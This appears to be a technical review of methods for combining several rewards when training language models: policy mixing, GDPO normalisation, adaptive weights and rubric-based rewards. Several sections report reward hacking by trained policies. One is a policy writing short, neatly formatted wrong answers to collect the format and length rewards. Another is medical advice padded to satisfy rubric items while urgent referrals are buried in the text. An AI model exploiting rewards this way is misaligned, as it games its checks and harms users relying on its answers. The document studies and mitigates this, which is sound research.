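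An equal mixture of three layers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than any single layer on each of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. This is useful if one setting is enough, but it gives users little reason to change the weights.

Shen and colleagues also trained on only those comparisons in which the more helpful response was the less honest one. Ordinary DPO on these conflicting labels lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. Their design raised both scores, to 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.35 for honesty with the helpfulness layer, and to 0.60 and 0.36 with the honesty layer. Opposite labels for the same pair should cancel out and leave the model roughly where it started, so the drop under ordinary DPO suggests that its training also became unstable.

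For criteria that a program can check, changing how the policy searches for an answer helped more than changing the weights. At each reasoning step, the policy generated several candidates, and a model trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct chose one. This raised the two-layer policy's accuracy from 72.5% to 80.0% and lowered engagement by less than two points. This method took about four times as long as choosing candidates at random.

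### Training policies to be mixed

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the mixture is already part of the training. The researchers argue that a weighted sum forces conflicting criteria to compete within each update, so the policy ends up worse on all of them. Their method trains one positive policy per criterion and a single negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any criterion. The mixed policy combines their logits z:

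$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k\,z_k^{+} - \gamma\,z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes typical failures less likely. With γ = 0.5, for example, a token that only the negative policy favours loses half a logit point for each point that policy assigns it.

All the policies share one backbone and differ only in a short learned prefix, a set of numbers that the backbone takes as input along with the question. Training the positive policies updates both the backbone and their prefixes, but training the negative policy updates only its prefix, which keeps bad behaviour out of the backbone.

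Liang and colleagues trained three small models to answer science questions correctly and in a required format. The table gives the share of answers that met both criteria on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Before training | Summed rewards | Multiplied rewards | Mixed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.00% | 6.25% | 9.60% | 28.35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.49% | 21.21% | 11.16% | 25.67% |
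| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.52% | 27.46% | 24.11% | 28.57% |

Mixing policies did best each time, mostly because the answers were better formatted. With the DeepSeek model, 81% of answers had the right format, compared with 17% for summed rewards, but accuracy was only 3.6 points higher. The advantage also shrank to about one point for the largest model. For the smaller Qwen model, the reported lead of 8.0 points over the strongest baseline in the overall average relies on a GPQA average printed as 58.45. The three GPQA measures actually average 47.6, and correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

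In theory, a developer can choose any weights after training, because the best policy for each criterion doesn't depend on them. In practice, the mixed policy writes the responses that all its parts train on, so the weights used during training influence what each part learns. A mixture very different from the one used in training could behave less predictably. The science results use only one mixture per model, so they test the quality of the training but not how well the weights steer the model.

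### Predicting a weighting before training on it

The most direct test of the geometric mean is to compare a mix of existing policies with a new policy trained on the combined reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) did this in *PoEM*, mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They trained policies on single rewards, including measures of vocabulary or readability, and mixed the policies token by token.

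In a mathematics experiment, one policy was trained to answer correctly and another was trained with a reward for length. For three combinations of the two rewards, the mixture of these policies came within 1.3 points of the accuracy of a policy newly trained on the same combination, and within 15 tokens of its average length. The closest single policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. Another experiment combined ArmoRM's helpfulness and harmlessness scores in three ways. Each time, the mixture's distribution over responses was closer to the trained policy's than the original model's was.

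Mixtures of policies trained with GRPO on simple text measures at first changed the original model too little. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a policy trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the original model as one trained on a single reward. A mixture moves less because the policies' changes partly cancel out. If two policies change the log-probabilities by equal but uncorrelated amounts, an equal mixture of them makes a change 0.71 times as large, which can be corrected by multiplying it by 1.41. With this kind of correction, the mixtures achieved 83 to 100% of the reward gain from training.

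A mixture can earn about as much reward as a trained policy without behaving like it, so a developer who uses a mixture as a preview should check more than its score. When the single-reward policies came from DPO on fixed pairs, the corrected mixtures still earned about as much reward as the trained policies, but in only 13 of 32 cases they were closer to the trained policy than the original model was. When the single-reward policies came from GRPO, the mixtures were closer in all 32 cases.

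The method can also choose the weights for a new reward. A developer scores some sample responses with that reward and finds the mixture of existing policies whose changes in log-probability best predict the scores. Coverage, which measures how well the mixture predicts scores on other samples, indicates whether to trust it. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by leaving out one reward at a time. They counted a mixture as a failure if it achieved less than half the reward gain of the policy trained on the omitted reward and was no closer to that policy than the original model was. Three of 23 mixtures with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage.

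This could save a developer many training runs, but running every policy at once takes a lot of compute, and nobody has shown that the method works for large models or long training. The sample responses may also include no examples of a rare exploit that reinforcement learning would find. A mixture could then look harmless even though training on the same reward would not be harmless.

### Answers that no weighting favours

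Even a perfect mixture can only reach responses that some weighted sum of the criteria would rank first, and weighted sums can miss balanced responses on the Pareto front. Suppose three responses score (2, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 2), and the weights sum to 1. The middle response always totals 0.9, while at least one of the others totals 1 or more, so the middle response never ranks first, even though the product of its two scores is the highest.

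Training on a weighted sum also makes the middle response rarer. If all three responses start with a probability of one third and β is 1, the middle one ends with a probability of at most 0.31, whatever the weights. With β = 0.25, the maximum is 0.25.

Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants balance on average or in each answer. A policy that gives the first response half the time and the third response the other half averages (1, 1), which beats (0.9, 0.9) on both criteria, but no single answer is balanced. If the criteria are accuracy and clarity, half the users get an accurate answer they can't follow, and the other half get a clear but wrong answer.

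Weights can also fail to control the average. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *One Model for All* with a simple game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They trained policies with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on wood, and nearly all the reward came from one activity or the other. In a simplified version where an hour's work brings either one fish or one piece of wood, a weight of 0.6 on wood makes every hour better spent on wood, so the policy never fishes.

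Their remedy treats the weights as a target for the rewards themselves. The policy takes the weights p in its prompt, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues. It trains with PPO on the weighted sum, using a separate advantage for each criterion, and incurs a penalty when its average rewards R differ too much from p:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\, p) - \phi\big)$$

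MSE is the mean squared difference, and φ is the allowed deviation. In the game, the resulting policy's rewards followed the requested proportions. He and colleagues also report better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups for language models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

The penalty applies to rewards above the target as well as below it. If p is (0.5, 0.5) and the policy could average 0.8 and 0.9, the penalty would pull both rewards down. The method therefore depends on scaling the rewards so that the target is compatible with good performance. The method controls only average rewards, so a policy could still meet the target by alternating between one-sided answers.

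Multiplying the rewards favours balance within each answer but makes training harder, because the product is 0 whenever one score is 0, and improving the other score then earns no credit. In the GPQA comparison, multiplied rewards did better than summed rewards with one model and worse with the other two.

### Do people know which weights they want?

Adjustable weights are useful only if someone can set them well. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they value with what they reward in model answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness, safety and creativity. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored every answer. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from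 21 models.

People differed little in their initial ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. The researchers therefore looked at how each person rated the qualities relative to one another.

Whether these priorities matched the scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple text features designed to represent the qualities. People who prioritised a quality did not give higher scores to answers with more of the matching feature. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely related to the scores as these features. But people who prioritised a quality did favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on it.

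The text features may have been poor measures. A reward head trained on human ratings is meant to predict how people perceive an answer, so weights on such heads may match stated priorities better than weights on text features do. Still, a user who asks for more factuality is describing an impression, and the head's score may not match it.

People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave less weight to length in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict how they weighted length. A length setting would therefore probably serve users better than asking them to rank abstract qualities and guessing from the ranking what length they want.

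A system could also infer the weights from a description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models and judge models a profile with about 200 statements of a person's values and four style preferences, then asked which of two answers the person would prefer. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when the profile contained only the relevant preferences. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. Even so, the gap suggests that these models have trouble finding the preferences that matter for a given question.

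Past scores offer little help in choosing a person's criterion weights. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people valued length and some other features, but half the participants had six or fewer conversations, too few to estimate these differences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11 points.

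## Normalising each reward separately: GDPO

A developer who knows which weights to use may still not get the balance they imply. Reinforcement learning usually needs one advantage for each response, so the developer has to combine the scores into one number, unless they mix policies instead of rewards. With GRPO, developers usually add the rewards and then normalise the total within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this order can erase differences between responses. Their method, developed at Nvidia, normalises each reward before adding them together.

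### Two responses and two tests

Let r_k be the score of a response on reward k. For a group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO computes

$$R = \sum_k r_k, \qquad A = \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. GDPO instead computes an advantage for each reward and adds these with weights w_k:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

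In the smallest case, the policy writes two responses, each scored pass or fail on two tests. The table uses equal weights and the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.

| First response | Second response | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both | Passes one | 0, 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| Passes one | Passes both | 1, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
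| Fails both | Passes both | 0, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |

In the last row, the second response is better on both tests, but GRPO gives it the same advantage as a response that is better on only one. The totals are twice as far apart, but the standard deviation is also twice as large, so dividing by it cancels the difference. Under GDPO, each test contributes 0.707. In the other rows, the two responses tie on one test, so that test contributes nothing.

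GDPO then normalises S across every response in the training batch:

$$\hat A = \frac{S - \mathrm{mean}_{batch}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{batch}(S) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this step mainly divides them all by the same number, and the last pair in the table still gets twice the advantage of the others. The step keeps the updates from growing as a developer adds rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

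Some GRPO variants skip the division by the standard deviation, which also separates totals of 0 and 2 from totals of 0 and 1. It doesn't help with two responses that have the same total for different reasons. In this group of four, one test is easier than the other:

| Response | Easy test | Hard test | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| B | Pass | Fail | +0.50 | +0.37 |
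| C | Fail | Pass | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| D | Fail | Fail | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO gives C, the only response to pass the hard test, the highest advantage. Within a group, its formula amounts to weighting each reward by w_k divided by that reward's standard deviation. For pass-or-fail tests, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all responses get the same result, so rare results count for more.

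GDPO still reduces several scores to one number, so it can lose distinctions between responses. In a group of two, if one response passes only the first test and the other passes only the second, GRPO and GDPO both give each response an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses with results of (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But under their formula the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so all three responses get zero.

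### Results for tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external tools, such as a search function. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the format of the response. The other, from −3 to 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard rose from 17.9% to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of responses in the right format rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

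GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the right format. This may be partly because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, so its advantage over GRPO in this experiment could come from that as well as from the distinctions it preserves.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 responses to each problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

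| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

On the hardest problems, GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but making answers much shorter still left all the trained models less accurate than before. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO every time for the smallest model. Results for the two larger models were mixed, with differences of less than one point.

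During training of the smallest model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, the GRPO run's correctness reward began to decline and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, while the GDPO run continued to improve. Liu and colleagues call this a partial collapse and attribute it to inaccurate advantages. Their explanation is plausible, but GDPO also changes how much each reward counts, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

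The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B. With one reward for passing test cases and another for short, correct answers, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points above GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors and fewer overlong responses. On the Taco benchmark, adding the third reward lowered GDPO's share of programs with errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but also lowered its pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%.

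### When one reward is much easier

A model can learn to shorten its responses faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this in DeepSeek-R1-7B by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

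GRPO's formula suggests one reason. Suppose every response to a problem is wrong, so that only length distinguishes them. With a length weight of 0.25, short responses total 0.25 and long ones total 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.25, and the advantages are the same as with a weight of 1. On problems that the model can't yet solve, lowering the weight therefore has no effect at all. GDPO applies the weight after normalising each reward, but the batch step can restore much of the lost influence if length drives most of the advantages in the batch. (The training used dynamic sampling, a technique that drops uninformative groups, so this may explain only a small part of the result.)

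Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one:

$$\tilde r_{length} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is short enough and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the plain sum, a correct but overlong answer and a wrong but short one both score 1. If the length reward is given only for correct answers, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 0, so the policy can't earn the length reward on a problem it gets wrong.

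This change improved GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. GRPO gained less, reaching 53.3% with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now produced steadily more overlong responses, as expected. Conditioning requires the harder reward to be reliable, because if a faulty checker marks a correct answer as wrong, the answer loses both rewards.

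### Tests by other groups

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the order of operations in *Two is better than one*. They trained models on mathematics without using correct answers, relying on two rewards computed from the model's own outputs. One was the share of sampled responses with the same final answer. The other, called self-certainty, was higher when the model predicted each next token more confidently.

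One experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B varied only whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were added together. On the GSM8K school maths problems, normalising each reward separately reached a peak accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 69.4% for the usual method of normalising the sum. By step 280 the gap had widened, with accuracies of 67.2% and 46.5%.

They also measured how strongly each reward influenced the update. With the usual order, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence as agreement between answers, although both had a weight of 0.5. A reward that varies more dominates the total, and dividing the total afterwards doesn't correct the imbalance. With separate normalisation, the two had similar influence. The gain in this case therefore seems to come mainly from putting the rewards on the same scale. A developer could try to do this with fixed weights, but the right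 weights would change whenever the spread of a reward changed during training.

Each condition was run only once. Separate normalisation didn't make training stable by itself. Both versions also penalised the 2% of tokens that most reduced the variety of the model's outputs. When Joarder and colleagues removed this penalty but kept separate normalisation, accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Neither reward checked whether answers were true, so no external signal could stop the decline.

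*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) applied the method to continuous rewards instead of pass-or-fail ones. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, with separate rewards for correct and useful statements, coverage of a reference caption, and writing quality. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

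| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

On all three benchmarks, adding the rewards before normalising them left the model worse than it was before training. This is the largest effect in any of these comparisons. The design of the rewards mattered just as much. When Ye and colleagues normalised each reward separately but stopped requiring that a statement refer to something a person could point to in the image, the captions filled up with remarks about serenity and balance, and scores fell to 39.2 on DCScore and −85.7 on CapArena.

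*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller differences, using runs repeated with different random seeds. For writing database queries, GDPO's average accuracy was 67.3% against GRPO's 65.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 71.6% against 70.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. On instructions with several constraints, GDPO led by 61.4% to 61.1% with one model and 56.7% to 56.5% with another, and both gaps are well within the variation between seeds. Each constraint in that task had a pass-or-fail reward on the same scale, so GDPO had less imbalance to correct.

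### Small differences can become large advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation treats every reward's variation as equally meaningful. Suppose a judge scores three responses 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 for clarity, and the differences are noise. Their advantages are −1, 0 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. HelpSteer2's coherence ratings would be particularly prone to this problem because they are bunched together and unreliable.

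A nearly constant pass-or-fail reward can cause problems even without noise. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct, and only one response, a correct one, has the wrong format.

| Response | Number | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 7 | +1.10 | +1.22 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |
| Wrong, right format | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |

Because only one response fails the format check, its format advantage is −3.75, while a correct answer gets only +0.97 for correctness. GDPO therefore pushes the policy away from a correct answer with a formatting slip almost four times as hard as from a wrong answer. This may be sensible if the wrong format would crash a program, but not if the slip is harmless.

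Adding a larger constant to each standard deviation would reduce the problem. With a constant of 0.1, the clarity advantages in the first example shrink from ±1 to ±0.09, while those for the widely spread scores shrink only to ±0.75. But the constant must suit each reward's scale, which brings back some of the tuning that GDPO was meant to avoid.

### Getting stuck on the easy rewards

Normalising each reward separately also doesn't determine which reward matters most. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct using GRPO with three equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers,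 which earn two of the three rewards.

They call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Each reward measured what it was supposed to, unlike in ordinary reward hacking, and the problem came from adding the rewards with fixed weights.

Such a policy has trouble recovering because GRPO gets an accuracy signal only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would have no correct ones about 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% of the time at 0.090. Normalising each reward separately can't create an accuracy signal in a group where every answer is wrong.

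In the final results, the untrained model averaged 55.9% accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks. Training with equal reward weights lowered this to 37.5% with GRPO and 52.5% with GDPO, so GDPO prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the others raised GRPO's result to only 45.9%. At that ratio, a correct answer that fails on format and length ties with a wrong answer that passes on both. (Long checklists can have the same problem, with many satisfied easy criteria outweighing a failed important one.)

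Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training. Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), gives each of the K rewards a priority U_k and a weight:

$$U_k = S_k V_k P_k, \qquad w_k = K\,\frac{U_k}{\sum_i U_i}$$

S_k is larger when a reward's average is below those of the other rewards, V_k is larger when its scores vary more relative to their average, and P_k is larger when it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.26 while format and length each average 0.9, and all three are pass-or-fail rewards with the same recent progress. The default settings then give accuracy a weight of about 2.65 and the others about 0.17 each. A wrong answer that passes on format and length earns about 0.35, compared with 2 if every reward had a weight of 1.

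With AMRP, GRPO reached 60.7% accuracy, but its average format score fell to 70.2, from 94.4 with equal weights. AMRP with GDPO reached only 57.2% accuracy. AMRP and GDPO may interfere with each other, since each changes how much a reward counts.

Fixed weights don't always cause this problem. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker model, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%. Another experiment took its rewards from ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads. These scores tend to rise together, and AMRP improved the Qwen model's overall ArmoRM score only from 78.9 to 79.5. Changing the weights matters most when the policy can raise one score without raising the others.

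### One advantage for every token

GRPO and GDPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If a database query has the right format but selects the wrong column, the penalty for the error also applies to the correct formatting, and the format reward partly cancels the penalty on the wrong column. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by placing each reward at the end of the sentence it applied to, but that requires scores for individual sentences.

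Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, estimates which tokens matter to each reward. After the policy writes a response, it processes that response again with extra information in the prompt: the required format, any error the generated query produced and the reference query. The policy then processes the response again with the information for one reward left out. For example, if removing the reference query greatly changes the model's prediction at a column name, MRTPO treats that token as relevant to the reward for a correct result.

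The size of the change at token t is a relevance score q_{k,t} between 0 and 1. With q̄_k as the average over the response, the token's share of reward k's advantage is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

The constant β sets how much a token's advantage depends on its relevance to each reward, and the weights average 1 over the response. Suppose β is 0.5, the format advantage is +0.25 and the correctness advantage is −0.97. GDPO gives every token their sum, −0.72. If the wrong column name is three times as relevant as average to correctness and irrelevant to format, its weights are 2 for correctness and 0.5 for format, and its advantage becomes −1.82. A formatting tag with the opposite relevance gets about +0.02, so it isn't penalised.

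In the database experiments, MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy with the smaller model, compared with 67.3% for GDPO, and 73.2% with the larger one, compared with 71.6%. On instructions with several constraints, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points. Zhai and colleagues also report faster convergence, but each response needs one extra pass through the model per reward, plus one shared pass. The method works best for a criterion that depends on a few identifiable tokens. Clarity may depend on the order and wording of a whole answer, so there may be little reason to give some tokens much more of the advantage than others.

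## Checklists of graded criteria as rewards

The GDPO experiments combined two or three rewards that stayed the same for every prompt. A rubric reward can combine as many as twenty criteria, and each prompt has its own. Someone, usually another language model, writes the criteria and gives each one a weight w_i, which is positive for things the response should do and negative for things it should avoid. A judge model then marks each criterion as met (s_i = 1) or not met (s_i = 0). The usual reward is

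$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator is the highest total a response can earn, and clipping turns any negative result into 0.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with severe acidosis who needs sodium bicarbonate. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq over four hours, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting one of the test results. It subtracts 1 point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection. An answer with the formula, the dose and the patient's data but no warning gets 5 + 5 + 3 − 1 = 12 of the 22 possible points, for a score of 0.55.

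In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues worded such pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns points for avoiding them. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as penalties because it raises every total in the group by the same amount, unless negative totals are clipped to 0. With penalties, clipping turns totals of −1 and −8 both into 0, so the policy can't learn that one answer is much worse than the other.

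### Rubrics against one overall score

The simpler alternative is to ask the judge for one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt. The best rubric method beat the single rating by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

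The best method did not add up separate verdicts, however. The judge read the whole rubric and then gave one score out of 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. The rubric's main benefit may therefore have been to tell the judge what a good answer contains. A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, points the same way:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
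| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall rating, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall rating, with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gain. In another comparison, the score was 34.9% with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with all of them. Removing the labels that marked the criteria's importance raised it to 38.8%.

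None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on human preferences, because the single scores came from a prompted judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, another 2025 paper, by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, uses checklists for preference tuning. The results of Gunjal and colleagues neither support nor contradict the broader claim in its title.

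### How easy criteria outweigh an essential one

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5 points and four easy ones worth 2 points each. An answer that meets only the four easy criteria scores 8/13 = 0.62. An answer that meets the essential criterion and one easy one scores 7/13 = 0.54, so training favours the answer that misses the essential criterion.

Raising the essential weight above 6 would reverse the order, but training might still improve performance on the easy criteria first. Suppose the same amount of training could raise either the chance of meeting the essential criterion from 20% to 30% or the chance of meeting an easy one from 50% to 90%. With an essential weight of 7, the first change adds 0.7 points on average and the second adds 0.8.

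*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a weighted sum of criteria and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, score the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

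Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy's answers were four times as long. When prompted with "My baby has a fever," it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required not burying the referral in text. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and a GPT-5.6 model preferred them in 94%.

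The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

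Their remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria are combined into a score and aims to keep what they require. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

In the example above, suppose one group contains the essential criterion and the one easy criterion that the better answer meets, and a second group contains the other three. The better answer now scores 7/13 = 0.54 and the other answer scores 6/13 = 0.46. But if one of those three criteria moves to the first group, the better answer completes neither group and scores 0, while the other answer scores 4/13 = 0.31. The benefit depends on which criteria the model groups together.

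The researchers also changed other parts of the training one at a time. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Medical policy, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
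| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the response limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the fall.

ProRubric's results are weaker evidence for requiring every criterion to hold. Asking the judge for one overall score worked just as well, as did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit. With a single group of criteria, about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled for a prompt received identical rewards, so those sets provided no training signal for GRPO.

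ProRubric also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so a policy can gain by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3 on appropriateness, so a developer with good example answers should compare that option first.

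With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue in a separate comparison, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there as well.

### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the criteria and the judge unchanged. At each training step, it drops a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. It computes the reward for all 16 responses to the prompt from the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

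They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded answers to prompts from separate benchmarks. The stronger judge's score is the gold score. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

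| Model size | Medicine: none, 30%, 50% dropped | Science: none, 30%, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

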